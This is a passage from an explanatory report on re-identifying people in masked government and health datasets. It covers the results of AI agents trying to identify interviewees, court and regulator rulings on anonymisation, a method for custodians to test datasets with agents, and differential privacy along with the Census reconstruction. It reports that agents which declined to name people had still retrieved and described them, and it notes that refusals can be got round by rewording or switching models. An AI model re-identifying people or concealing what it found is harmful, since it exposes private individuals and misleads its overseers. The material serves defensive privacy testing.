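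Maier and colleagues could link almost nobody in the German discharge letters after masking. In AgentDoxx, by contrast, the attacker could search the web, and the interview subjects had published the same facts elsewhere. Hospital patients usually have not done that, so their letters may be safer than these interviews.

The success rates in the table are also higher than they would be for all 822 people. In the full set, the best agents found fewer than 80% of the people whom at least one agent identified. In this sample, the best agents found 97% before masking, so the sample seems to contain unusually easy targets. The table is more useful for comparing the protections than for estimating how many people each would protect.

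### Telling an agent not to identify anyone

A privacy instruction is the easiest protection to add, because the custodian doesn't have to change the data or the software. With Ko and colleagues' tables, agents received an instruction not to use shared columns to match people, and to offer overall statistics instead. Matches during ordinary analysis fell to between 0% and 7%, and the share of ordinary analysis tasks that the agents completed fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

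The instruction reduced task completion more when users asked the agent to identify a particular person. Claude 4.5 completed 99% of these tasks without the instruction and 45% with it. A data custodian may want many of these refusals, so the drop in completion of ordinary analysis tasks is a better measure of how much the instruction hinders a government planner.

The instruction was less reliable in AgentDoxx, where the user's request still told the agent to identify the interviewee. The average success rate fell from 75% to 22%, but the effect varied widely by model. GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting fell from 95% to zero, GPT-5 Mini at its lowest setting fell from 62% to 58%, and Llama 4 Maverick's success rate rose slightly. A custodian can't assume that an instruction will work with one model because it worked with another, or even that it will work with the same model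 at a different setting.

Across all the models, agents obeyed the instruction and declined to name anyone in 989 of 1,716 attempts, but in 37% of those cases the person's real name had appeared in the search results. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified nobody correctly in its answers, but it had retrieved the right name for 62% of the interviews.

This happens because the agent searches before it writes its answer. It can't predict whom a search will reveal, and once the results arrive, the name is in the text it is working from. At that point, the most the instruction can do is stop it from repeating the name.

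The experiment's design also affected the results, because the software required most of the models to search at least once, whatever the instruction said. The three models that could skip searching retrieved the right name for 26% to 33% of the interviews, while six of the eight set-ups that had to search retrieved it for 57% to 71%. The overall figures may therefore overstate how many people agents would expose if they could choose not to search.

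A retrieved name is a privacy problem even if the user never sees it. The agent might use it in a later step, or the software might store it in a log that other staff can read. The search company also receives whatever details the agent typed from the masked record. And 58% of the answers that withheld a name still described the person, sometimes with an employer and a specialty, so anyone reading such an answer could repeat the search.

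A custodian who reviews only an agent's final answers would miss most of this. Reviewing its searches too would reveal it, but only after the agent had sent the details outside the custodian's systems. For masked government records, removing the agent's web access is safer than telling it to use the web responsibly.

### What nobody has tested

The main results are difficult to compare directly because each team chose its people differently.

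| Study | Records | People correctly matched | Precision | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 interviews that mentioned publications | 6 (25%) | 6 of 7 top-rated matches | Some matches may fit several co-authors |
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 Hacker News accounts | 226 (67%) | 90% | Users had published their real identities |
| Ko and colleagues, Netflix | Pools of 1,000, two ratings known | 79% with GPT-5 | – | Small pools, and no names to find |
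| Ko and colleagues, AOL | 40 search histories | 10 (25%) | – | Researchers chose promising histories |
| Thees and colleagues | 43 simulated location traces | 18 (42%) | 18 of 19 | Small sample with exact home locations |
| Wen and Li | 822 artificial interviews | 47–48% for the best five set-ups | 89–97% for confident answers from the six strongest | Everyone had a public profile |

None of these experiments used a restricted-access, linked government dataset. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test in which an agent with web access tries to name people in masked census, tax or health tables. The nearest recent test on health records used German discharge letters, which are free text, and the attackers couldn't search the web. Ko and colleagues used invented tables with ten rows. None of the teams tested an agent that could only ask for totals, or one that had to get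 approval before seeing more data.

A government table could be harder to attack than an interview, because its columns may be coarse and many of the people in it have never written about themselves online. It could also be easier, because it may combine dozens of facts about each person and may cover the whole population, which makes a unique match more likely to be correct. The existing results therefore don't show whether an agent would identify 1% of the people in such a table or 40%.

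The results will also become outdated quickly. On the 143 AgentDoxx interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) succeeded 42% of the time with web search, while GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) succeeded 95% of the time. The newer model also belongs to a more capable class, so the 15 months between them don't account for all of the gain. Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, in November 2026, after Wen and Li's tests. A custodian who relies on a failed attack as evidence of safety would need to repeat the attack as new models appear.

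## Testing a masked dataset with an agent

No published test measures how many people an agent could name in a linked government dataset, so a custodian who wants to know has to run one. The custodian should first decide what result would be acceptable. European law provides part of the answer, and in 2026 regulators in France and Italy applied that law to large collections of coded medical records.

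### Means reasonably likely to be used

Under the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, a masked record is still personal data if someone could identify the person by means "reasonably likely to be used". The law's preamble lists factors to consider, including the cost of identification, the time it takes and the technology available. Under the Court of Justice's earlier case law, a method doesn't count if it is illegal or would take so much time, money and labor that the risk of identification is insignificant. UK law has kept essentially the same test.

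Agents change most of these factors because an attempt may now cost about $2 and take 17 minutes, as in the Swiss location study by Thees and colleagues.

The answer also depends on who holds the data, as a dispute in the EU showed. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors. It sent some of the comments, identified only by codes, to the auditing firm Deloitte. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, that the SRB hadn't told them about the transfer.

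The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025) that pseudonymized data are not always personal data for every holder. Codes may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone even though the sender still can. Chiara (2025) calls this view "relative" in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*. But the SRB still had to tell people about the transfer, whether or not Deloitte, the recipient, could identify them, because that duty arose when the SRB collected their comments and knew who had written them.

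A custodian who holds the key therefore holds personal data, while a university team with an extract may or may not. The custodian needs to test the dataset separately for each kind of recipient, using the outside data and software that the recipient could realistically get.

### The decisions against IQVIA

IQVIA, whose software masks records for the NHS platform, tried to use the SRB ruling in France. Its French subsidiary ran two databases covering tens of millions of patients, one supplied by about 14,000 pharmacies and the other by several thousand doctors. According to *Health data* (2026), a summary by the French regulator CNIL, the company argued that the records were anonymous and that data protection law didn't apply.

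CNIL rejected this argument in May 2026 and fined the company €5 million. A single code linked each patient's records over time, and the records were detailed enough for someone to identify patients by combining them with public information. CNIL also pointed out that IQVIA had applied for permission to process personal data and had never disputed that the data was personal before the SRB ruling. The fine was for failing to inform patients and for breaking the conditions of that permission. For example, IQVIA had no system for regularly analyzing connection logs to detect abnormal activity.

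France's highest administrative court had already ruled similarly in February, when it rejected challenges by three companies in the Cegedim group to fines totaling €1.8 million. *France's High Court Clarifies the Boundary Between Pseudonymization and Anonymization* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) reports that one of the companies' databases held 13.4 million consultations under 4 million patient codes. According to Inside Privacy's *France's Highest Administrative Court Upholds CNIL's Standard on Anonymization*, the court ruled that such data remain personal unless the risk of re-identification by the company is insignificant. The court applied the approach from the SRB case and found the data too detailed to meet that standard.

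The Italian decision, from September 2026, is the most useful for a custodian planning a test, because IQVIA had evidence that the re-identification risk was low. Its Italian subsidiary held records on about a million patients of 800 family doctors. Hennis (2026), in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*, reports that two assessments had rated the risk as low. One used k-anonymity and produced a "final risk value" of 3. The Italian regulator, the Garante, said that k-anonymity covers only some of the columns and can leave people at risk of being singled out. The assessments also came from a company in IQVIA's own group.

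The Garante instead considered whether anyone could isolate one person in the data, link that person's record to other data, or infer something new about them. If any of these is possible, the data are not anonymous. IQVIA's intentions were irrelevant, because the ability to re-identify people was enough. Rijo (2026), in *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients*, notes that IQVIA gave drug companies only aggregated reports, but this didn't make the database behind the reports anonymous. The SRB ruling didn't help IQVIA either, because the company had designed the data flow and was more than a recipient. The Garante fined IQVIA €7 million, and the company has reserved the right to appeal.

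Part of the database had a much simpler flaw. Doctors had typed names, tax codes and addresses into free-text fields, and IQVIA hadn't checked what its software extracted. EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing*, a summary from the board that coordinates European regulators, reports that the database directly identified about 3,370 patients, or roughly one in 300. A custodian should check for identifiers left in free text before paying for an agent to try anything harder.

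Few linked datasets that contain individual rows will count as anonymous by this standard, because they gather each person's records under one code, which both regulators objected to. The custodian should assume that data protection law applies, as NHS England already does, and use an agent test to measure how well the masking works. Neither regulator's summary mentions anyone being named through the codes, so a failed attack may be a weak legal defense, while a successful one would make it very hard to argue that the data is anonymous.

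The GDPR's definition of personal data may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which DWF's *Tech / Data* (2025) describes as an attempt to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would write a version of the relative approach into the GDPR. It has no effect unless the European Parliament and national governments adopt it, so a custodian should check its status before relying on it. The French and Italian decisions used the existing definition.

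### The motivated intruder

The ICO's guidance gives custodians a practical way to apply the UK's legal test. It describes a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone in the data but has no prior knowledge. The intruder can use the internet, libraries and public records, and can question people who might know more, but has no hacking skills or special equipment and won't break into a building.

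A motivated intruder test will now underestimate what an intruder can do unless the tester uses an agent. It will also miss what a former partner could do if they already know when the target was in the hospital, so the custodian should test that case separately.

### Choosing the targets

The law gives no figure for an insignificant risk, so the custodian has to set the highest re-identification rate it will accept, preferably before anyone has seen the results. This limit is easier to judge as a number of people than as a percentage. In a dataset of a million people, a rate of 0.1% means that 1,000 could have their medical and tax histories exposed.

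The tester also needs to know the right answers. The most realistic targets are people whose real records are in the dataset and who have agreed to the attack. Their employers, neighbors and online presence, if any, are real. But they may not be typical, as in the Swiss study, where most had LinkedIn profiles.

A tester can also plant records of invented people in a copy of the dataset. The web contains nothing about these people, so the tester also has to create material for the agent to find, such as a website for an invented vet's practice and perhaps a news story about her. The results then depend on how many clues the tester includes, so planted records are better for checking for a particular weakness, such as a look-up table that an agent can find, than for estimating how many real people are at risk.

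A random sample can miss a risk that is concentrated in a small group. Suppose 20,000 of the million people have a very rare job or illness, and an agent can name a fifth of them, or 4,000 people, but nobody else. A random sample of 100 would include only two people from the rare group on average, and about two-thirds of such samples would produce no correct names. The custodian can use counts of unique rows to find this group and draw a separate sample from it.

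Some volunteers should have no record in the file. If the tester removes 50 volunteers' rows and the agent claims to find 10 of them, the tester learns how often the agent reports false matches. These volunteers also show how much an agent can guess without their records. If it correctly guesses whether volunteers have high blood pressure for 70% of those removed and 74% of those still in the file, the records probably added little.

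### Searching without leaking the records

An agent's web searches pass details from masked records to a search company, so a careless test could expose people who never agreed to take part. The tester can avoid this by splitting the work, and the right split depends on the direction of attack.

To imitate someone looking for a known person, the tester gives a volunteer's name to an agent that has no access to the dataset, and the agent collects public facts about the volunteer from the web. The tester then copies those facts into an isolated environment, where a second agent looks for the matching row. The second agent has no internet connection, so the masked records stay on site.

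A test that goes from a record to a name is harder to contain, because the agent has to search the web for details in the record. The tester can limit the agent to the volunteers' rows, given one at a time. The agent also needs to know whether a row is unusual, so a program inside the isolated environment can report how many people in the full file share that volunteer's birth year, district and job. The agent should be able to read web pages but not fill in forms or contact anyone.

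If the model runs on an outside company's servers, the rows go there too, so the custodian needs either an agreement covering this or an open-weight model on its own computers. Outside testers need the custodian's written consent, because re-identifying people without it can be a crime in the UK. Someone who isn't running the attack should keep the answer key, do the scoring, and promptly delete any names the agent got wrong, since they belong to people who never volunteered.

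### Outside data, budgets and models

A result means little unless the tester records what the agent could look up. One run might allow only the open web, another might add a commercial marketing file, and a third might add three facts that a colleague would know. The custodian can compare the runs to see which columns to change. For example, if the success rate rises from 2% to 15% when the agent gets a property register, the custodian should probably make the housing columns coarser.

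Each target should have the same budget, for example $5, 30 minutes and 50 searches. The tester should note how much of the budget the agent had used when it found each correct name. If many successes come just before the budget runs out, a larger one would probably produce more. An attacker who wants one politician's record could spend thousands of dollars, so a few targets also need a test with a far higher limit.

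Attackers can also try again. If the tries were independent, an agent that succeeds 10% of the time would have a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>). Tries usually aren't independent, because someone with no public presence is hard to find every time. Repeating the test a few times will show how much extra attempts help.

The tester should use several models, including open-weight ones, and report the best model's score and the number of people whom at least one model named. These figures are more useful than the average score across models, since an attacker will choose the best model.

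### Scoring more than correct names

Here are invented results for 100 volunteers whose records are in the file:

| Outcome | Volunteers |
|---|---|
| One name, correct | 4 |
| One name, wrong | 6 |
| Short list that includes the right person | 15 |
| Short list that doesn't | 5 |
| No answer | 62 |
| Refusal | 8 |

Recall is 4%, and 40% of the single names are correct. A custodian who reported only these figures would leave out the 15 people on short lists. If each list has five names, an attacker who picks one at random from each would correctly identify three more people on average. She might identify all 15 with a few phone calls.

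A short list of candidates can also lead to attribute disclosure, for example if all five rows show the same illness. The tester should therefore record how many candidates remain and what they have in common. This also brings the test closer to the Garante's test, which covered inference as well as identification.

Wrong names need their own count because a false match can harm someone too.

### What no successes in 100 trials means

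Suppose an agent tries to identify 100 randomly chosen people and fails every time. The true success rate could still be about 3%. If the rate is *p*, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>. The usual 95% confidence limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/100</sup> ≈ 0.03

A rate of 3% would expose 30,000 people in a dataset of a million. For larger tests, dividing three by the number of people tested gives almost the same answer as the full formula.

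| People tested, none named | Highest plausible rate | People in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. They apply only to the models, budget and outside data in the test. Running ten models on the same 100 people still gives a sample size of 100.

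The range is also wide when the agent succeeds only a few times. If it correctly names two people out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%, or 2,400 to 70,000 people in a million. If the custodian sampled a rare group separately, it should calculate one range for that group and another for everyone else.

At $2.24 each, 3,000 attempts would cost less than $7,000, but recruiting 3,000 volunteers would be much harder. A custodian with a lawful basis for the work could test more people's records by giving an offline agent a saved copy of a public register and checking its matches against the real identities. This test covers only one source of outside data, but it sends nothing to the web.

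### The cost of attacking everyone

A million attempts at $2.24 each would cost about $2.2 million, which a large company or a foreign government could afford but a curious neighbor could not. At 17 minutes each, the attempts would take one agent 32 years, or 1,000 agents running at once about 12 days. A provider might notice someone running 1,000 agents, unless the attacker used open-weight models. The cost and time per attempt come from a different task, matching location traces to people, so the custodian should replace them with figures from its own test.

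Dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate gives the cost of each correct name. At a success rate of 1%, each correct name costs $224. At 0.1%, it costs $2,240, and the attacker also has to tell the correct names from the wrong ones.

A sensible attacker would target people with rare traits rather than pick rows at random. In the earlier example, she could use a simple program to find the 20,000 people with such traits and have agents try to identify only them. This would cost about $45,000 and take less than six hours with 1,000 agents. If a fifth of the attempts succeeded, she would have 4,000 names at about $11 each. Averaging the cost over the whole population can therefore make identification look like a disproportionate effort even when it is cheap for the people most at risk.

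### Results that mislead

The tester should plant a few records of invented people that any competent attempt would solve, such as one containing an unusual job title that also appears on the person's website. If the agent misses these, its failures on real records are not evidence that the masking protects people, because the search tool may be broken or the agent may not be trying very hard.

Refusals can make a poorly masked dataset look well protected. If a model refuses 80 of 100 requests and correctly names five people in the other 20, its overall success rate is 5%, but its success rate on the requests it attempted is 25%. An attacker could get around the refusals by rewording the request or switching models. The tester should therefore report refusals separately and give the refused cases to a model that will attempt them.

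Some apparent successes come from the model's training data. For example, a model tested on the AOL logs may have been trained on articles about the woman whom reporters identified. The sign is that the agent gives a correct name before any search result contains it, or in a run with no web access. If too many of the volunteers are famous, the success rate will be higher than it would be for the general population. But the tester shouldn't discard successes that come from training, since a real attacker's model would identify the same people that way.

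An agent can also identify someone without saying so in its final answer, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in the AgentDoxx experiment. The tester can detect this by searching the full log, including the pages the agent opened and any notes it wrote, for each volunteer's name.

The custodian can easily spot a sample with too few unusual people by comparing it with the whole file. If 2% of people in the file have a unique combination of job and district but nobody in the sample does, the test has missed a group that is probably easier to identify.

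### When to test again

The custodian cannot tell from the results what a later model will do, so they should date each result and keep the test materials, including the answer key and a saved copy of the outside data. Running a new model on the same materials shows whether it is better at re-identification. A second run on the live web shows whether people have become easier to find. Small changes may be due to chance. For example, a rise from two successes to five among 100 people is well within normal variation.

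The custodian should repeat the test whenever a clearly stronger model appears, another agency adds columns, or analysts' agents gain a new tool. A large data leak or a new public register is also a good reason to repeat it. Twice a year seems a reasonable minimum while models are improving this quickly. Waiting for a regulator to find the problem would take too long. PPC Land's *CNIL fines IQVIA €5M for health data warehouse breaches* (2026) reports that French inspectors visited IQVIA in 2021, almost five years before the fine.

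If a new model re-identifies people in a controlled-access dataset, the custodian can remove columns or suspend access. The custodian can't undo publication, so a file meant for publication should pass the test by a much wider margin than one kept under controlled access.

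## Releasing only statistics with differential privacy

A custodian can withhold the rows and give analysts and their agents only totals, averages and other statistics. An outsider then has no row to match with a news story. But exact statistics can still expose people when someone combines enough of them, and an agent can ask thousands of questions in an afternoon. Differential privacy adds random noise to every answer and limits what all the answers together can reveal about one person.

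### What exact answers give away

In the differencing attack on the Northmoor vet, one query counted 37 people with epilepsy and another, which excluded vets, counted 36. A rule against reporting counts below ten wouldn't stop this attack, because both counts are above ten.

Rounding helps only until the attacker adjusts her questions. Rounded to the nearest five, 37 and 36 both become 35, which hides the vet's epilepsy. But if the attacker also has epilepsy and lives in another district, she can add herself to both groups. The true counts become 38 and 37, which round to 40 and 35, and the difference reveals that the vet has epilepsy.

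In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved a much more general result about reconstructing secret data from approximate counts. Suppose a secret column records whether each person has ever claimed a benefit. An attacker can ask how many people in any group have claimed, and the system's answer is always within E of the true count. If she asks about every possible group, she can rebuild the column with at most 4E entries wrong.

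In the proof, she searches for any column of guesses that agrees with every answer to within E. At least one exists, because the true column meets this condition. Among the people she wrongly marks as claimants, the true count is zero, so the system's answer for that group is at most E. Her own count must be within E of that answer, so the group contains at most 2E people. By the same argument, she wrongly marks at most 2E people as non-claimants. In a dataset of a million people, with errors of up to 1,000 in every answer, she would get at least 996,000 people right.

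Nobody can ask about every possible group in a population of a million, but Dinur and Nissim also found a fast attack that needs only somewhat more random questions than there are people. It works if the errors are well below the square root of the number of people, which is 1,000 for a population of a million. To prevent this attack, a system that answers unlimited questions has to be quite inaccurate, however it produces its errors.

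Published tables carry the same risk, even though the attacker doesn't choose the questions. Suppose an agency publishes these facts about a street with three residents, two women and a man: their average age is 44, the youngest is 30, the median age is 36, and the women's average age is 33. The three ages add up to 132, so the oldest resident is 66. The women must be 30 and 36, because no other pair averages 33, so the man is 66. Together, these harmless-looking statistics reveal every resident's age and sex.

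### The definition, and noise for one count

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's record. A randomized procedure M satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

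At ε = 1, no output can be more than 2.72 times as likely with the vet's real record as with any other record in its place. At ε = 0, the output wouldn't depend on anyone's record, so it would be perfectly private but useless.

The standard method for a count is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. One person can change a count by at most 1, so the probability density of noise of size x is (ε/2)e<sup>−ε|x|</sup>. The average size of the noise is 1/ε, and it is below about 3/ε 95% of the time.

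Suppose the system answers the epilepsy question at ε = 1 and reports 38.2. If the vet has epilepsy, the true count is 37 and the density at 38.2 is ½e<sup>−1.2</sup>, or 0.151. If she doesn't, the true count is 36 and the density is ½e<sup>−2.2</sup>, or 0.055. The first density is 2.72 times the second, which is exactly the limit for ε = 1. No answer can give the attacker stronger evidence, because the two possible true counts are only 1 apart. Some answers give weaker evidence, and 36.5 gives none because it is equally likely either way.

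An attacker can still subtract one noisy answer from the other. If she starts out thinking epilepsy is as likely as not, and guesses "epilepsy" when the difference is above one-half, she will be right about 62% of the time. If she already knows everyone else's diagnosis, she can skip the second question and be right about 70% of the time. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) treats the attacker's problem as a test between two possible datasets that gets harder as the noise grows.

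Differential privacy adds very little error to a single count. At ε = 1, the noisy count is off by 1 on average, compared with 2.5 for rounding to the nearest ten.

Sums need more care, because one very rich person could change a district's total income by hundreds of millions of pounds. The custodian has to cap incomes, for example by treating every income above £200,000 as £200,000. The noise added to the total then has an average size of £200,000 at ε = 1. That adds about £200 of error to the average income of 1,000 people, but £20,000 to the average of ten.

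### Epsilon as a limit on belief

By Bayes' rule, an attacker who sees an answer should multiply her odds by the ratio of the two probabilities, and differential privacy caps that ratio at e<sup>ε</sup>. A 1% suspicion means odds of 1 to 99. At ε = 1, those odds can rise to at most 2.72 to 99, a probability of about 2.7%.

| ε | A 1% suspicion can rise to | A 50% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|
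| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 88% |
| 5 | 60% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 99.995% |

These are upper bounds for the most revealing output possible, and most outputs reveal less. They limit only how much the attacker's belief can change, so someone who is already 90% sure of the vet's diagnosis could become 96% sure at ε = 1.

The same limits apply to a more capable attacker. The definition doesn't depend on her computing power, her method or what she already knows, and the custodian can publish its code and the amount of noise as long as the random draws stay secret. Anything she does with an answer, including giving it to a future model, is a calculation on that answer, and no calculation can distinguish two possibilities that the answer itself doesn't distinguish. An agent with web access can bring in outside facts, but these only change the belief it starts with.

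Differential privacy has a big advantage over masking because a custodian doesn't have to revise ε when a stronger model appears. With masking, the custodian has to test the file again by attacking it with the new model.

### Ten thousand questions

The ceiling on ε applies to everything ever released from the dataset, so each answer uses up part of it. Under the simplest composition theorem, the epsilons add up. Two answers at ε = 1 use 2 in total, and a hundred use 100. This holds even if someone asks the same question repeatedly to average away the noise, or bases each question on earlier answers, as an agent does.

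Suppose a custodian sets a privacy budget of ε = 1 and an agent requests 10,000 counts, which would take under three hours at one query a second. If the privacy losses simply add up and the budget is split evenly, each count gets ε = 0.0001, and the noise added to it has an average magnitude of 10,000. The reported number of people with epilepsy in Northmoor, for example, might be −6,400.

Better composition theorems rely on the fact that each answer nudges the attacker's belief up or down at random, so many of the nudges cancel out. They require a small concession, δ, which is roughly the chance that the limit fails. For k answers at ε<sub>0</sub> each, the "advanced" theorem gives:

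total ε = ε<sub>0</sub>√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε<sub>0</sub>(e<sup>ε<sub>0</sub></sup> − 1)

When ε<sub>0</sub> is small, the first term dominates, and it grows with the square root of the number of questions. With δ at one in a billion, each of 10,000 counts can have ε<sub>0</sub> ≈ 0.0015. Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, allows slightly tighter accounting than Laplace noise.

| Method, for 10,000 counts at a total of ε = 1 | Average noise per count |
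|---|---|
| Simple addition | 10,000 |
| Advanced composition, Laplace noise | about 660 |
| Gaussian noise with newer accounting | about 520 |

An error of 520 hardly matters in a count of 500,000 women, but it makes a count of 37 epilepsy patients useless. Future mathematical work can't fully solve this problem for small counts, because Dinur and Nissim showed that accurate answers to enough questions always let someone reconstruct the underlying data.

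The custodian can do much better by choosing the statistics in advance. The region of a million people has 16,000 combinations of birth year, sex and district, and the custodian can publish a count for each. Each person is included in only one count, so changing one record affects at most two of them. Publishing all 16,000 therefore uses no more of the privacy budget than publishing two. At a total of ε = 1, the noise would shift each count by an average of 2, up or down. An agent can then add up the counts however it likes without using any more budget. A district's total combines 160 counts whose errors partly cancel, so it would typically be off by about 36 people out of 10,000.

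The drawback is that the agent can ask only about those three columns. If the custodian adds job group and family size, there are four million cells, most of them empty, and the typical error in a district's total rises to about 570. A fixed set of tables is clearly better for a planner with predictable needs, because supporting open-ended questions makes the totals less accurate.

When the budget runs out, the system must permanently stop answering new questions about those records, though it can still repeat old answers because that uses no budget. This is hard to accept in a working government department, so there will be pressure to reset the budget. Resetting a budget of ε = 1 every month allows a total ε of 12 in a year. Giving ten teams separate budgets of ε = 1 allows a total of 10 if the teams pool their answers or if one agent works for all of them. If the teams share one budget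 instead, a careless agent can use it up on trivial questions and leave none for important ones.

An agent that doesn't know the answers are noisy may also report a difference of 300 between two districts as real when it is only noise, so the system should return the typical size of the noise with each answer.

### Rebuilding the 2010 census

The US Census Bureau, the most important government user of differential privacy, adopted the method after attacking its own data. It had published billions of statistics from the 2010 census, many of them for single blocks, and had protected them mainly by swapping some households' records between areas.

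The Bureau's researchers took a set of these tables and treated each figure as an equation, as in the street with three residents. They used software to search for records that fit all the equations for a block. This produced 308.7 million records, each with a block, sex, age, race and ethnicity but no name. To add names, the researchers matched the records on block, sex and age with files that contained names and addresses. John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, reported the results in a 2021 court declaration, after Alabama sued over the new protections.

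| Test | Share of the population |
|---|---|
| Reconstructed record matches a real one exactly | 46% |
| Matches if the age may be off by a year | 71% |
| Correctly named, using commercial data | 17% (52 million people) |
| Correctly named, using the Bureau's own names and addresses | 58% (179 million people) |

With commercial data, about 38% of the names were correct. With the Bureau's own data, which stands in for excellent outside information, about 75% were correct. An outside attacker couldn't have checked which names were correct.

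Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, population researchers at the University of Minnesota, objected in 2022 that the Bureau had no control group. They filled simulated blocks with people of random age and sex and found a match for about 53% of them by chance. When they also gave everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity, about 41% matched on age, sex, race and ethnicity, not much below the Bureau's 46%.

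Krishnamurty Muralidhar, who studies data privacy at the University of Oklahoma, argued that many different sets of records fit the same tables. Each set would match names to records differently, so an attacker who has one set has no reason to trust it.

Abowd and colleagues answered both objections in 2023. They showed that for 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fits the tables when adults' ages are grouped into ranges. An attacker can establish this from the published data alone, which answers Muralidhar's objection for those blocks but not for the rest. To answer Ruggles and Van Riper, they looked at 3.4 million people in those blocks who were the only person of their age and sex in their block and whose race or ethnicity differed from the block's most common one. Guessing the most common value would be wrong for all of them, but an attacker with accurate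 names, ages and addresses would have been right 95% of the time.

Ruggles and Van Riper were right that the 46% figure proves little, and the Bureau should have published a baseline from the start. The later study is much stronger evidence, because it concerns people whose answers an attacker couldn't have guessed from their neighbors. As for the harm, the attacker must already have the person's name, address, age and sex, and learns only race and ethnicity. If a custodian published equally detailed tables from a linked dataset, the same method could reveal a diagnosis or a benefit claim.

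### The epsilon for 2020

For the 2020 redistricting data, the Bureau added noise to counts from the national level down to individual blocks, but it published some figures exactly, including state populations. Data users complained that trial data with a privacy budget of ε = 12.2 was too inaccurate, and in June 2021 the Bureau settled on ε = 19.61, of which 17.14 was for the tables about people. Later tables had their own budgets.

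The worst-case guarantee at an epsilon of 17.14 provides almost no protection. It allows an attacker's odds of being right to grow by a factor of about 28 million, so a guess with a one-in-a-million chance of being right could rise to over 96%.

The real protection was better than that limit suggests, because an attacker would need an extremely lucky output to get near it. For Gaussian noise, we can calculate how often the best possible attacker would be right. If she knew everyone else's answers and thought two possible answers from one person equally likely, she could use all the tables about people in the redistricting data to pick the correct one about 87% of the time. An attacker who didn't know everyone else's answers would do worse. The Bureau also divided the privacy budget among many tables and levels of geography, so any one block count had only a small share. Still, a custodian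 who copies the Bureau's epsilon for health records should know that 87% is well above the 73% ceiling at ε = 1.

### The ban on noise for 2030

The Census Bureau had planned to use noise again for the 2030 census. Its *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* describes how a working group compared ten methods, including suppression, rounding, three kinds of swapping and synthetic data. The group chose differentially private noise, which the Bureau calls "formally private", for block populations. One of the group's seven criteria was whether the Bureau could track the total risk of disclosure over time. A notice on the page now warns that the plan is out of date.

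On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned "noise infusion" in all statistical products from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order makes coarsening, such as rounding, grouping and using ranges, the preferred method and allows the agencies to withhold figures only as a last resort. In *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the Census Bureau interprets the ban as also covering record swapping and synthetic data, and attributes it to concern that noise made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. The Bureau plans to release trial data for 2030 in mid-2027. The 2020 results will not change.

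Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026), in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, report that the Bureau's acting director told a conference in August that confidentiality law still forbids publishing anything that would permit re-identification, including by reconstruction. So the Bureau has to prevent reconstruction by publishing less instead of adding noise. Its leaders pointed out that the last redistricting file without noise was for 1980. That file had less detail on race, no count of people old enough to vote, and block data only for some areas.

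Johnson and Bowen note in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the Bureau itself has called protections like those of 1980 insufficient. In *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)* (2026), the Association of Public Data Users (APDU) expects rural areas to lose the most, giving the example of Kansas, where 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 residents. It also says that even critics of the 2020 noise are worried about the order.

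APDU argues that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding. The comparison with rounding to the nearest ten shows that this is true when an agency releases only a few counts. It's less obvious for thousands of counts, because the noise in each has to grow with the number released, while the rounding error stays the same. But rounded counts also get riskier as more are released, and the agency has no theorem for calculating by how much. Desfontaines makes the same point in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, arguing that the trade-off between privacy and accuracy remains even if noise is banned.

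The Bureau still permits some random methods, including random subsampling and probabilistic rounding, according to Jarosz and colleagues. Probabilistic rounding resembles noise but may not satisfy the definition of differential privacy at any ε. For example, if a system leaves a count of 35 unchanged but rounds 36 up to 40 one time in five, an attacker who sees 40 can rule out 35 as the true count.

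The order applies to only two agencies. It exempts staff working papers that carry a disclaimer and reports by outside researchers working in the government's secure data centers. Data custodians elsewhere can still use differential privacy, though APDU fears that other federal agencies will follow the Bureau, as they have before.

### Evaluating a guarantee

A custodian can't judge a vendor's claim of "differential privacy" without knowing ε, δ, whose data the limit protects, and which releases it covers. NIST, the US standards agency, has published guidance on judging such claims. Near and Darais (2023), in a draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, warn that two products with the same ε and δ aren't comparable if one protects a person and the other protects a single event. The final version, by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), comes with sample code that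 shows how different amounts of noise affect the results. It doesn't offer an easy rule for choosing ε, and Gary Howarth, a co-author, said in NIST's announcement that there is "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness".

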